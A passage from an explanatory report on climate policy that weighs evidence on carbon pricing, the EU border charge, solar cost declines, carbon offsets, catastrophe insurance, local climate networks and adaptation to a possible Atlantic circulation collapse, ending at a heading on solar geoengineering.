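Governments can also abolish carbon prices. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, after two years. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20 per cent in 2025, largely because Canada ended its charge on fuel. Yet research announced by Taylor & Francis in 2026 names Australia, Canada and Japan as countries where higher fuel taxes could greatly benefit the climate.

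### How much carbon prices have cut emissions

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. Each evaluation compared actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the price. The review found statistically significant cuts of 5 to 21 per cent in 17 of the schemes.

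| Scheme | Average price in the period studied | Estimated cut |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), power stations in north-eastern US states | $3 | 21% |
| Eight regional pilot markets in China | Under $8 | 13.1% |
| EU permit market | $20 | 7.3% |
| British Columbia carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% |
| Average of all schemes | – | 10.4% |

The schemes with the lowest prices made the largest cuts, but this doesn't mean that low prices work better. China had many cheap ways to cut emissions. RGGI began at about the same time as the American shale gas boom, which made it cheaper to switch from coal to gas.

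The published estimates are probably too high on average, because journals prefer statistically significant results. If a scheme cuts emissions by 5 per cent and a typical study has a standard error of 4 percentage points, only estimates of about 8 per cent or more would be significant, and publishing only those would exaggerate the effect. When the team kept only the studies with enough data to detect a plausible effect, the average cut fell from 10.4 to 6.8 per cent, and the range across schemes became 4 to 15 per cent.

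Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Power of Carbon Pricing* that even this is too confident. The original team had also tried removing studies with design problems, but combined the two filters only in its supplementary material. With both filters, 13 schemes still showed significant cuts. When Piseddu and colleagues also judged each study by whether it could detect its own scheme's average effect, nine were left: the eight Chinese pilots and RGGI.

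The last filter tends to exclude schemes with small effects, whether or not they work, because a study needs much more data to detect a 5 per cent cut than a 20 per cent one. Piseddu and colleagues accept that the same noisy data can't show that carbon pricing fails. The evidence that carbon prices can cut emissions is therefore good, but the size of the cut is uncertain for most individual schemes.

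If carbon prices had cut all the emissions they now cover by 6.8 to 10.4 per cent, they would have lowered global emissions by only 2 to 3 per cent. UNEP's central estimate is that keeping warming below 2°C requires a 24 per cent cut by 2035.

Higher carbon prices should cut emissions more. In *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions*, Kohlscheen, Moessner and Takats studied 121 countries and found that raising a carbon tax by $10 a tonne lowered emissions per person by 1.3 per cent at first and 4.6 per cent in the long run. If each further $10 had the same proportional effect, a $50 rise would eventually cut emissions per person by about a fifth. Few places have tried prices that high, and Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found fewer than ten studies of schemes with an average price above $30 a tonne.

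### Carbon prices alongside other policies

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, searched 41 countries for sudden drops in emissions that economic growth, population and weather could not explain, then checked which of about 1,500 policies had changed at around the same time. Most evaluations instead start with a policy and look for its effect. The study found 69 drops, averaging 19 per cent of a sector's emissions, and matched 63 of them to a policy.

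The other policies may still have reduced emissions, because the method could detect only cuts of at least 4.5 to 13 per cent, depending on the case. Some of the matches between policies and emissions cuts may also be coincidences, because the 1,500 policies were spread over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, so a typical sector in a country saw a new or stricter policy about once every three years.

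About 70 per cent of the matched drops in emissions followed a combination of policies. In Britain, electricity emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for power stations. Earlier research attributed most of the fall to the carbon price, but the government had also subsidised renewable energy, tightened air pollution rules and announced an end to coal power. Taxes, including fuel taxes, were the only type of policy that worked about as well alone as in combination in every sector.

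In poorer countries, by contrast, the team found no large drop in electricity emissions following a carbon price. Prices there were often too low, according to the OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025), and where the state sets electricity prices, power companies may have little reason to respond. If all 41 countries repeated the average success once in each sector, they would close 26 per cent of the gap between expected emissions in 2030 and the Paris goals.

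### Leakage and the EU's border charge

A carbon price in one place gives firms a reason to produce somewhere else. In a review of economic models, Branger and Quirion (2014) found that 5 to 25 per cent of the emissions cut by a group of countries would reappear elsewhere. The share can be higher for electricity, which crosses borders easily. Fell and Maniloff (2018) estimated that about half of RGGI's cut in power-station emissions reappeared in neighbouring states, which greatly weakens one of the strongest results in the meta-analysis. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) found no sign that multinational companies had moved emissions out of the EU in response to its permit market. But the EU had given heavy industry most of its permits free, so these firms had little reason to leave.

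Free permits also weaken the incentive to build cleaner factories, so the EU is replacing them with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). Since January 2026, the charge has applied to firms that import at least 50 tonnes a year. They have to declare the emissions from making the goods and hand over matching certificates, first by 30 September 2027 (ICAP). The certificates cost the same as EU permits, at €75.36 a tonne in the first quarter of 2026 (S&P Global).

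The charge starts low because European producers still receive most of their free permits. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the EU's benchmark for that steel is 1.5 tonnes. In 2026 the importer can deduct 97.5 per cent of the benchmark, so it pays for 0.54 tonnes, or about €40. Once free permits end in 2034, it would pay for both tonnes, or €151 at the same carbon price.

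Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad from the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM), and the EU has said that Turkey's new permit market counts (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). A foreign government that charges its own exporters can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. This makes CBAM a weak form of Nordhaus's climate club, whose tariff would apply to all of an outsider's goods. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 manufactured products from 2028 (Silva 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). The deal includes an "emergency brake" for when prices spike, and it still needs formal approval.

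The border charge covers only a small part of foreign industry. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, calculates that the exports it covers make up 0.8 per cent of China's flat steel output. Exporters could also send their cleanest goods to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. If Chinese firms did this, their bill for 2034 would fall from €1.4 billion to €303 million, and higher European prices would leave them €147 million better off overall. Global emissions would hardly change unless the extra demand led them to build more clean plants.

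Developing countries, including India and South Africa, object that the EU's carbon border charge imposes the EU's carbon price on them. *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, 2026) adds that the charge could favour places with cheap renewable power, but only if they can afford to invest.

### Why solar panels and batteries became cheap

Manufacturers often cut costs as they gain experience, and economists describe this with a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past output doubles. If the fall is 20 per cent, the cost after n doublings is

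cost = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

A product that starts at 100 costs 80 after one doubling, 64 after two and 51 after three.

Solar panels have followed this pattern for decades. Roser (2020), in *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?*, estimates that their price fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative installed capacity. Panels cost $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after inflation, and by 2025 Chinese factories were selling them for around $0.10. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from large new solar plants cost 41.7 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024. Battery packs have become more than 90 per cent cheaper since 2010 and averaged $108 per kilowatt-hour in BloombergNEF's 2025 survey.

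A learning curve doesn't show why prices fall as output grows. Higher output can lower prices, but lower prices also raise sales and therefore output. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) tried to separate the causes by modelling each part of a solar panel's cost, such as silicon, labour and factory size. They attributed about 60 per cent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market. The best known of these is Germany's law of 2000, which guaranteed solar producers a high price for 20 years. German households paid for it through their electricity bills, and other countries also benefited from the cheaper panels that followed.

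China then built solar factories on a scale no other country matched. Local governments offered cheap land and credit, and according to the International Energy Agency, Chinese firms invested more than $50 billion in solar manufacturing between 2011 and 2022, ten times as much as Europe. China came to hold over 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every stage of production.

Competition and trade also made solar panels cheaper. Helveston, He and Davidson (2022) estimated that if the United States had bought a growing share of its panels from domestic suppliers after 2006, they would have cost 107 per cent more in 2020. The figures were 83 per cent for Germany and 54 per cent for China. Competition has since pushed some prices below cost, and several of the largest Chinese manufacturers made heavy losses in 2024 and 2025. Today's lowest prices therefore partly reflect excess capacity and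 may not last.

These estimates cover different periods and overlap, so they don't add up to a full account. But they do show that governments helped make solar power cheap. They also show how much a few countries can do without a treaty, because Germany and China lowered the cost for every other country. In the heating example from the previous section, a fall in cost from 100 to 80 was enough for the city to go ahead.

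Cheaper panels solve only part of the problem. The world had about 2,200 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2024, including about 600 added that year. At that pace, capacity would double in under four years, but doubling three times would take about 26 years. Panels are also now a small part of the cost of a solar plant compared with land, labour and grid connections. A country can also add solar power to meet new demand without closing any coal plants.

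Other technologies may not follow the same curve. Grubler (2010) found that French nuclear reactors became more expensive as the country built more of them, probably because each was a huge project and the designs kept changing. In *Help humanity be prepared for when shit hits the fan*, the charity Founders Pledge argues that extreme warming is most likely if both climate diplomacy and the spread of wind and solar power fail. It therefore supports neglected options that would still be useful in that case, such as advanced nuclear reactors and deep geothermal energy. This is a sensible hedge, but nobody knows whether these options will become cheap in time.

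### Offsets

A firm can also pay someone else to cut emissions and count the cut as its own. Each offset credit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided or removed from the air, but it is hard to estimate what would have happened without the money. For example, the owners of a forest might predict that loggers will clear 1,000 hectares, then claim credit for saving 900 when only 100 are lost. If similar forests nearby lost the equivalent of 200 hectares, the project saved only 100, and eight in nine of its credits are worthless.

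Probst and colleagues (2024) combined studies of projects that had issued carbon credits for nearly a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. They estimated that less than 16 per cent of the credits represented real cuts in emissions.

| Type of project | Share of credits that represented real cuts |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a gas from refrigerant factories | 68% |
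| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind farms in China and forest management in the United States | No significant cut |

The wind farms produced clean power, but developers would probably have built them anyway. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (Fernández Salguero, 2025), a review, cites a study of 40 forest projects in which deforestation was 47 per cent lower than in comparable areas. The absolute reduction was small, so a project can protect some forest and still sell far too many credits.

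Bad carbon credits can waste money and also leave emissions higher than they would have been without the credits. Suppose a firm emits 100 tonnes and would have cut 20 of them itself. If it instead buys credits for all 100 tonnes, and only 16 tonnes of the credited reductions are real, total emissions fall by 16 tonnes instead of 20, while the firm advertises that it has reached zero.

Reformers have tried to raise standards for carbon credits. In 2024 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent body, refused its quality label to credits issued under the existing rules for renewable energy, which made up about a third of unused credits. That year, states also agreed on rules for a new UN credit market under the Paris Agreement. The World Bank reports that buyers now pay more for credits from highly rated forest projects and for credits that airlines can use to meet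 international rules. However, its *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) puts the stock of unused credits at almost a billion tonnes in 2024, so old credits could stay on sale for years.

Credit quality will soon affect official targets too. The EU aims to cut its emissions by 90 per cent from their 1990 level by 2040, and up to 5 percentage points of that can come from foreign credits. If the EU used all 5 points and the credits were no better than the ones Probst and colleagues studied, the real cut would be about 86 per cent.

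### Insurance that pays on a measurement

Insurance might pay for part of the damage from an abrupt climate change, though it can't prevent one. Ordinary insurers send someone to assess the loss, which can take months. Parametric insurance instead pays a fixed sum when a measurement, such as wind speed or rainfall, passes an agreed level.

A catastrophe bond often uses the same kind of trigger. Investors put money into a secure account for about three years and receive interest plus a premium from the government or insurer that wants protection. If the trigger occurs, some or all of their money goes to that government or insurer. If a bond pays 7 per cent a year above the safe interest rate and has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything, its investors earn on average about 5 percentage points a year more than the safe rate, as a reward for taking the risk.

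In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million bond for Jamaica that would pay out if the air pressure at a hurricane's centre fell far enough within set areas. Hurricane Beryl caused serious damage that July, but its pressure stayed too high and Jamaica got nothing from the bond. The much stronger Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, and within two weeks the World Bank announced that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million. This covered less than 2 per cent of the damage, which was about $8.8 billion.

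### Why pooling fails when everyone loses at once

Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth $100,000 and each with a 1 per cent chance of burning down in a given year. It expects 100 fires a year and will almost never see more than 130, so a premium of $1,300 per house covers the losses in nearly every year. If the houses instead shared a 1 per cent annual chance of a wildfire that destroyed them all, the average loss would be the same, but a year with a wildfire would cost the insurer $1 billion against $13 million in premiums.

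For n equal risks, each with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with every other, the standard deviation of the average loss is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Selling 10,000 policies reduces the uncertainty to 1 per cent of σ if losses are uncorrelated, but with a correlation of 0.1 it never falls below about 32 per cent of σ, however many policies the insurer sells.

Insurers protect themselves against regional disasters by buying insurance from reinsurers that operate worldwide. A Florida hurricane doesn't make an earthquake in Japan more likely, so a reinsurer can cover both. It couldn't diversify this way against a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, which could damage harvests on several continents for decades. The world's reinsurers had roughly $750 billion of capital in late 2025, whereas a loss of 5 per cent of global output would exceed $5 trillion in a single year.

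Insurers can also leave a market. In May 2023 State Farm, the largest home insurer in California, stopped selling new policies there, and it later said it would drop about 72,000 existing ones. Many owners turned to the state's insurer of last resort, which had to collect $1 billion from private insurers after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The causes of State Farm's retreat included growing fire risk and state rules that limited premiums and did not let insurers base them on forecasts of future fires.

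The withdrawals show that insurers respond quickly to losses they expect within a year or two, but they provide little evidence of what insurers think about tipping points. A home policy usually lasts a year, so an insurer can ignore the risks of 2050 for now and raise the price or leave the market when those risks arrive. The homeowner and the bank behind a 30-year mortgage bear the long-term risk.

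### Does any market price tipping risk?

Market prices reflect gradual warming. Schlenker and Taylor (2021) found that the prices of futures contracts tied to temperatures in American cities had followed the warming trend projected by climate models. Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2019) found that houses exposed to rising seas sold for about 7 per cent less than similar houses at the same distance from the beach.

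Neither temperature contracts nor coastal house prices isolate the risk of tipping. The contracts end within months, and a discount on a coastal house could reflect the risk of ordinary flooding as well as the risk of an ice sheet collapsing. Carbon permit prices don't measure the risk of tipping either. They depend on how many permits a government issues, so a finding that a threshold was twice as close wouldn't change them unless traders expected the government to respond.

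Someone could try to create such a market with a bond that paid out if the Atlantic circulation fell below 6 Sv. A three-year bond would be nearly useless, because most of the danger lies decades ahead. A 50-year bond would tie up investors' money for decades, and they would have to trust that the account holding it would still be worth something after a global disaster. The trigger would also have to use the average flow over several years, because the flow fell by about 30 per cent in 2009–10 and then recovered.

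Renaissance Philanthropy's *Systemic Climate Risks are Underpriced and Underresearched* (2025) compares systemic climate risk today to mortgage risk before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks assumed that defaults in different places were largely independent. It argues that catastrophe bonds only redistribute money after a disaster, and recommends that donors spend 1 to 2 per cent of their climate budgets on research into catastrophic risks and ways to prevent them, including direct intervention in the climate. The point about correlation is sound, but if no market prices tipping risk, that risk cannot be called underpriced, and the case for such research has to rest on the science.

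Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) combined models of eight tipping points and found that including these tipping points raised the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide by about 25 per cent, with a one-in-ten chance of more than doubling it. A government that set its carbon tax equal to the estimated damage would therefore raise a $100 tax to $125. The study probably leaves out much of the danger. In its model, a weaker Atlantic circulation slightly reduced total damage because it offset some of the warming, but the model includes little of the harm from lost rain and failed harvests.

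## Cities, regions and communities: what local action has delivered

Carbon prices cover less than a third of the world's emissions, and no market pays anyone to prepare for a tipping point. Cities, regions and communities have tried to fill both gaps. Many have promised deeper emission cuts than their national governments have, and many are preparing for storms, floods and heat.

### Targets and results in European cities

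The EU Covenant of Mayors, one of the largest networks of cities with climate pledges, had more than 10,000 members when Angel Hsu and colleagues assessed it in 2020. *Are European cities delivering on their climate commitments?* (2020), their summary for Carbon Brief, covers the 1,066 cities with enough data. The team calculated how fast each city's reported emissions had fallen and assumed that pace would continue. On average, the cities had promised a 24 per cent cut and achieved about 15 per cent, and nearly 60 per cent of them were on track for their 2020 targets.

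The share of cities on track is probably lower across the whole network, because cities that monitor their emissions are likely to be the more active ones. The cities on track also had slightly easier targets, averaging 23 per cent against 25 per cent for the others. Cities with more ambitious targets, above 21 per cent, cut their yearly emissions per person by about half a percentage point less than the rest.

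A city can also meet its target without doing anything, because emissions from electricity fall in every city when the country replaces coal power with wind. Only 432 of the 1,066 cities cut emissions faster than their country did. Roughly half would have done so if pledges had no effect and these cities were otherwise typical, so this result is no sign that the pledges helped.

The EU's Joint Research Centre reported in 2026 that over 2,300 European municipalities had cut their energy use by 6 per cent since their first inventories, and expected them to fall short of their own estimates for 2030. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *European cities plan to compensate for a fifth of their emissions* (2026), cities' net-zero plans rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air to offset the last fifth of their emissions, and few explain how.

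### Comparing members with non-members

Researchers estimate the effect of joining a network by comparing members with similar places outside it, as others have compared countries with and without Kyoto targets. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

*Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?* (Lot, Goyal and Hoppe, 2025) tested whether joining C40, a network of large cities that expects its members to adopt a climate plan in line with the Paris Agreement, lowers a city's emissions. The study followed 795 cities in rich and middle-income countries from 2002 to 2018, including 40 that joined C40 during that time, and found no significant effect. It could have missed a small one. The average C40 city emitted 32.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the results are compatible with cuts of up to 0.8 or 1.2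 million tonnes, depending on the method, or up to about 4 per cent.

The emissions data are a further weakness. They come from a global map that spreads each country's fuel emissions over its territory, mainly according to the location of power stations and the brightness of lights at night. If a city insulated its homes, its emissions on the map would barely change. In one version of the analysis, emissions also dropped in the year before cities joined C40. Lot and colleagues could not tell whether the cities acted early to qualify or C40 attracted cities that were already cutting emissions.

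The study also covered Copenhagen and Bogotá, where the network had raised or maintained ambition but done little to help the cities carry out their plans. A shortage of money and conflicts with national policy were among the main obstacles. Copenhagen had planned to become carbon-neutral by 2025, but dropped that target date in 2022 after a carbon-capture project at its waste incinerator failed to qualify for state funding.

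Satellites measure cities' emissions independently of the cities' own accounts. Eos, a science magazine, reported in 2026 on a study of methane from 92 cities. Between 2020 and 2023, emissions rose by 10 per cent in C40 cities and 12 per cent in the others, although C40 aims for a 34 per cent cut by 2030. The pandemic makes 2020 an unusual starting point, but it affected both groups. The Max Planck Institute for Chemistry's *Global urban methane emissions are growing more than estimated* reports that conventional accounting had put the rise at only 1.7 to 3.7 per cent. A city that relies on such accounts could wrongly conclude that its policy is working.

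### A small effect in Finland

Hinku, a network of Finnish municipalities, provides better evidence of an effect. To join, a council must vote for an 80 per cent cut in emissions between 2007 and 2030, appoint a contact person and set up a climate working group. *Impact of a climate network* (Karhinen, Peltomaa and colleagues, 2021) compared 37 members with Finland's other municipalities from 2005 to 2017. One institute had calculated emissions for all 310 municipalities in the same way, and few countries have data this consistent.

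| What the comparison allows for | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|
| Weather and a separate energy-saving agreement | −12.0% |
| Also population, income and education | −4.5% |
| Also commuting, type of area and living space | −4.6% |
| Also the local economy, party politics and fuel prices | −3.1% |

About three-quarters of the apparent effect of joining the network disappeared once the team allowed for other differences between the municipalities. The remaining reduction in emissions was 3.1 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. Members' emissions were at the expected level in the two years before they joined, which makes it less likely that the network attracted municipalities whose emissions were already falling. In 60 per cent of the municipalities interviewed, staff said that joining had affected concrete measures such as energy renovations or solar power.

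Even the 3.1 per cent estimate may be too high. The published equation gives every municipality its own baseline but has no term for changes that affected the whole country in a particular year. Emissions fell in 292 of the 310 municipalities, partly because Finland's electricity became cleaner. Members joined partway through the period, so the estimated effect of membership may include some of that national decline. The researchers also work for the institute that coordinates Hinku.

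Hinku's effect on Finland's total emissions is small. By the end of 2018, its members had 14 per cent of the country's population. If they also produced 14 per cent of its emissions, a 3.1 per cent cut in their emissions would lower the national total by about 0.4 per cent. That may still be good value, since the network mainly provides advice and contacts, but a 3.1 per cent cut is far from the 80 per cent the members promised.

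### US states since the federal retreat

The governors of Washington, New York and California founded the U.S. Climate Alliance in 2017, after President Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. It now has 24 governors, whose states and territories produce about 60 per cent of the country's economic output. The U.S. Climate Alliance (2025) reports that its members' net emissions fell by 24 per cent between 2005 and 2023, compared with 16 per cent in the rest of the country.

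The gap is real, but it doesn't measure what the alliance achieved. The comparison starts 12 years before the alliance existed, and the members were states whose voters already supported climate policy. Some of the fall in their power-station emissions may also have been offset by increases in neighbouring states, as happened with the north-eastern permit market. And a state can build clean energy without a climate pledge. Texas, which is not a member, produces more wind power than any other state, helped by transmission lines that its regulators approved.

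The alliance's next target is a cut of at least 50 per cent by 2030. Its members had achieved 24 per cent by 2023, so they would have to reduce emissions by about 6 per cent every year to reach it. In 2023 they reduced them by 3.5 per cent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that most states with 2030 goals are not on track and that some have begun to weaken or drop them, as voters worry about inflation and energy prices.

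New York has retreated furthest from its climate targets. Its 2019 law let citizens sue if the state failed to enforce the regulations needed to meet them. Environmental groups sued when the state fell behind, and in May 2026 the state replaced its 2030 target with one for 2040. Governor Kathy Hochul had called the old goals "costly and unattainable", according to ESG Today's *New York Governor Signs Law Pushing Back State Climate Goals*. Connecticut has lowered its 2030 renewable energy goal from 40 to 29 per cent, and Rhode Island's governor has proposed moving a deadline for fully renewable electricity from 2033 to 2050, as Good Morning America reported. But states such as Massachusetts and Washington still have binding near-term climate laws, according to E&E News' *Most other states keep climate laws intact as New York weakens targets*.

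New York's legal duty therefore had the same weakness as the Kyoto Protocol, which Canada left when it was going to miss its target. Governments can usually withdraw from commitments they have made. The governors who retreated mostly cited energy bills, which fits the theory that local governments act when local benefits cover local costs.

American states have not so far made up for the loss of federal climate policy. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that US emissions rose by 2.4 per cent in 2025, although a cold winter contributed. The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability calculates that the country could still cut emissions to 56 per cent below their 2005 level by 2035, but only if the federal government resumes climate action after 2028.

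### Preparation: many plans, few measured results

Free-riding should be less of a problem when preparing for climate change than when cutting emissions. For *A systematic global stocktake of evidence on human adaptation to climate change*, Lea Berrang-Ford and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to screen more than 48,000 scientific articles, and a large team of researchers then read the 1,682 that described people actually adapting. Most of the measures were local and small, such as a farmer changing crops, and households carried out more of them than any other group. Hardly any of the articles showed that the measures had reduced risk.

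Planning has improved since then. *Quality of urban climate adaptation plans over time* (Reckien et al., 2023) found that about half of 327 European cities had a plan by 2020, and that newer plans were better. Monitoring was still among the plans' weakest points, so it will remain hard to tell which ones worked.

There is now some evidence that adaptation has reduced deaths from heat. Elisa Gallo and colleagues (2024) estimated that heat killed more than 47,000 people in Europe in 2023, and that the toll would have been 80 per cent higher if people had been as vulnerable as in the early 2000s. Their method compares death rates at the same temperature in different periods, so it can't separate the effect of a city's heat plan from that of air conditioning, better health care or national warnings.

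### Cyclones in Bangladesh

The strongest case for local preparation comes from the coast of Bangladesh, where three cyclones of similar strength struck over 37 years. The country's weather service recorded top winds of about 225 km/h in each.

| Cyclone | Storm surge | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 3–10 m | 300,000–500,000 |
| 1991 | 4–7 m | About 138,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | 5–6 m | About 4,200 |

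After the 1970 disaster, the Red Cross and what became the Bangladesh Red Crescent set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, and the government became a partner in 1973. Small teams of volunteers in each coastal community receive the forecast by radio, raise signal flags and go from house to house with megaphones. They help people reach a shelter, then search for survivors and give first aid. By 2007 the programme had more than 40,000 volunteers. About three million people left their homes before Cyclone Sidr arrived that year.

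The volunteers' warnings were not enough without shelters for people to go to. The programme was almost 20 years old when the 1991 cyclone killed 138,000 people, and the coast had only a few hundred shelters. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Caryn Bern and colleagues, 1993) reports a survey of what happened to 1,123 people. Nearly 22 per cent of those who had not reached a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who had reached one survived. The survey was not random, but that is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

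By 2007 Bangladesh had more than 2,000 cyclone shelters, many of which serve as schools for the rest of the year. Villages could not have paid for them. The national government provided forecasts, evacuation orders and embankments and paid some of the programme's costs, while foreign donors and lenders paid for much of the construction. In 2014 the World Bank approved $375 million to build 552 more shelters and improve 450 others.

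Preparation probably doesn't account for the whole fall in deaths. Sidr came ashore near the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest that absorbed part of the surge, while the 1991 storm hit a crowded coast further east. Bangladeshis had also become richer and lived in stronger houses. But these differences alone can't explain a 97 per cent fall in deaths between two comparable storms. Property was harder to protect, and Sidr caused about $1.7 billion in damage.

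The programme also had advantages that preparation for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) would lack. Cyclones return every few years, so volunteers can practise and planners can correct mistakes. Forecasters can see a storm coming days ahead, and it passes within hours.

### What a town could do about sudden cooling

Most local planners are preparing for heat rather than sudden cooling. Davide, Melica and colleagues (2026) reviewed municipal climate plans and found that the most common hazards were extreme heat, heavy rain and drought, with heat receiving the most attention. This focus is reasonable while sudden cooling remains so uncertain, and some measures would help in either case.

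| Measure | Worth having without an AMOC collapse? | What the town can't provide itself |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans and drills | Yes, for storms and power cuts | Forecasts and national rescue services |
| Food reserves | Yes, for wars, bad harvests and export bans | Grain to refill them |
| Insulation and backup heating | Yes, for lower bills and ordinary cold spells | Fuel and electricity |
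| Higher flood defences | Yes, where seas are rising anyway | Often most of the money |
| Trials of hardier crops | Partly | Plant breeding and fertiliser |
| Deeper water pipes | Hardly | A forecast of how cold it will get |

A town could buy a 90-day food reserve for about $14 per person, plus the cost of storing the grain and replacing it before it spoils. A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day, which 0.62 kg of grain can supply, so a town of 100,000 people would need about 5,600 tonnes for 90 days. At $250 a tonne, that comes to $1.4 million. The same stock could cover a 10 per cent shortfall for about two and a half years. The town would have to buy the grain in a year of good harvests to avoid worsening a shortage.

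National governments hold most of these reserves. Finland keeps enough grain for at least six months of normal consumption. Norway, which had sold off its stocks, began rebuilding them in 2024 and aims for 82,500 tonnes by the end of the decade. The government describes this as three months' supply, based on how much grain Norwegians usually eat, but it would provide about a quarter of the calories the country's 5.6 million people need over that time. Norway cited the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change in general as its reasons. Although it wasn't planning for an AMOC collapse, the grain would partly prepare it for one.

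If a measure is useful only in a colder climate, a town can reduce the cost by waiting until the infrastructure involved needs replacing anyway. Digging up a city's water pipes just to lay them below the reach of hard frost would be prohibitively expensive, but laying replacement pipes deeper adds much less to the cost. But a city that replaces 1 per cent of its pipes a year would need a century to finish, and north-western Europe could cool by several degrees within decades.

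A collapse of the AMOC could raise the sea around the North Atlantic by as much as a metre, on top of the rise from melting ice and warmer water. London's flood defence plan, Thames Estuary 2100, has a schedule that can be adjusted as conditions change, instead of one based on a single forecast. The Environment Agency, a national body, tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the existing walls, and brings work forward if they change faster than expected. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising some defences from 2065 to 2050.

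### Iceland's security risk

Iceland has gone further than its neighbours in treating an AMOC collapse as a distinct danger. In September 2025 its National Security Council designated the possible collapse a national security risk, the first time it had done so for any effect of climate change, the American broadcaster KEYT reported. The climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, had briefed the government on new research the month before. Withers and Jacobsen (2025) report in *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current’s possible collapse* that the decision lets ministries plan for worst cases. The ministries are looking at energy, food, infrastructure and international transport, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

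These steps are research and planning, and Iceland has not announced any large construction. Hot water from underground heats about nine in ten Icelandic homes, so a colder climate alone would not leave people without heating. But the country grows only about 1 per cent of the grain its people eat, and sea ice could close in around its ports and fishing grounds. Iceland could store food and adapt its harbours, but it would still need other countries to have grain to sell.

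Other governments in the region are mostly still gathering evidence. In October 2024, 44 climate scientists wrote to the Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the Nordic governments cooperate, to warn that the risk had been greatly underestimated. Norway's environment ministry wants more research before deciding whether to call the collapse a security risk, according to Down To Earth's *Another Ice Age?*. Britain's main contribution so far is ARIA's attempt to build an early-warning system.

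Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* (2025) recommends that governments agree on responses in advance, so that a warning automatically releases money and supplies. Its model is FEWS NET, an American famine-warning network whose forecasts can trigger aid. FEWS NET went offline for several months in 2025 after the United States cut foreign aid, which shows the risk of relying on one funder.

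### Should local resilience come first?

Some campaigners think climate policy should now start with resilience and let emission cuts follow. They argue that projects such as restored wetlands avoid the free-rider problem and bring benefits that residents can see. In their view, people who prepare for floods together would also take climate change more seriously, and those who discover the limits of preparation would become keener to cut emissions.

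The part about incentives is sound, but there is less support for the claim that preparation leads to emission cuts. Amanda Carrico and colleagues (2015) tested the opposite worry, that talk of adaptation makes people complacent, in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* In their experiments, reading about adaptation did not reduce Americans' support for cutting emissions. That removes one objection to the strategy, but the experiments did not test whether preparation leads to actual cuts.

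The places in most danger can least afford to protect themselves. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* estimates that developing countries will need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2023 they received $26 billion in public money from abroad, less than a tenth of that. Renaissance Philanthropy describes a cycle that can widen the gap, in which a country borrows to rebuild after a disaster, the interest uses up money it would have spent on protection, and the next disaster does more damage. If every town relied on its own money, Copenhagen would be well protected, while the coast of Bangladesh would have volunteers but few shelters.

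Some shocks are also too large for any local plan. Hurricane Maria in 2017 caused losses worth 226 per cent of Dominica's yearly economic output, and the island recovered with outside help. Such help would be much harder to find if many countries lost harvests in the same years. Food reserves would give farmers time to change crops and governments time to negotiate over exports, but they would run out long before the Atlantic circulation recovered.

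## Solar geoengineering: when one actor could change the climate for all

Local preparation can't stop an AMOC collapse, and emission cuts may come too late to prevent one. Some researchers therefore want to know whether governments could cool the planet directly by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. A country that did this would change the climate for everyone else.

### How the particles would cool the planet

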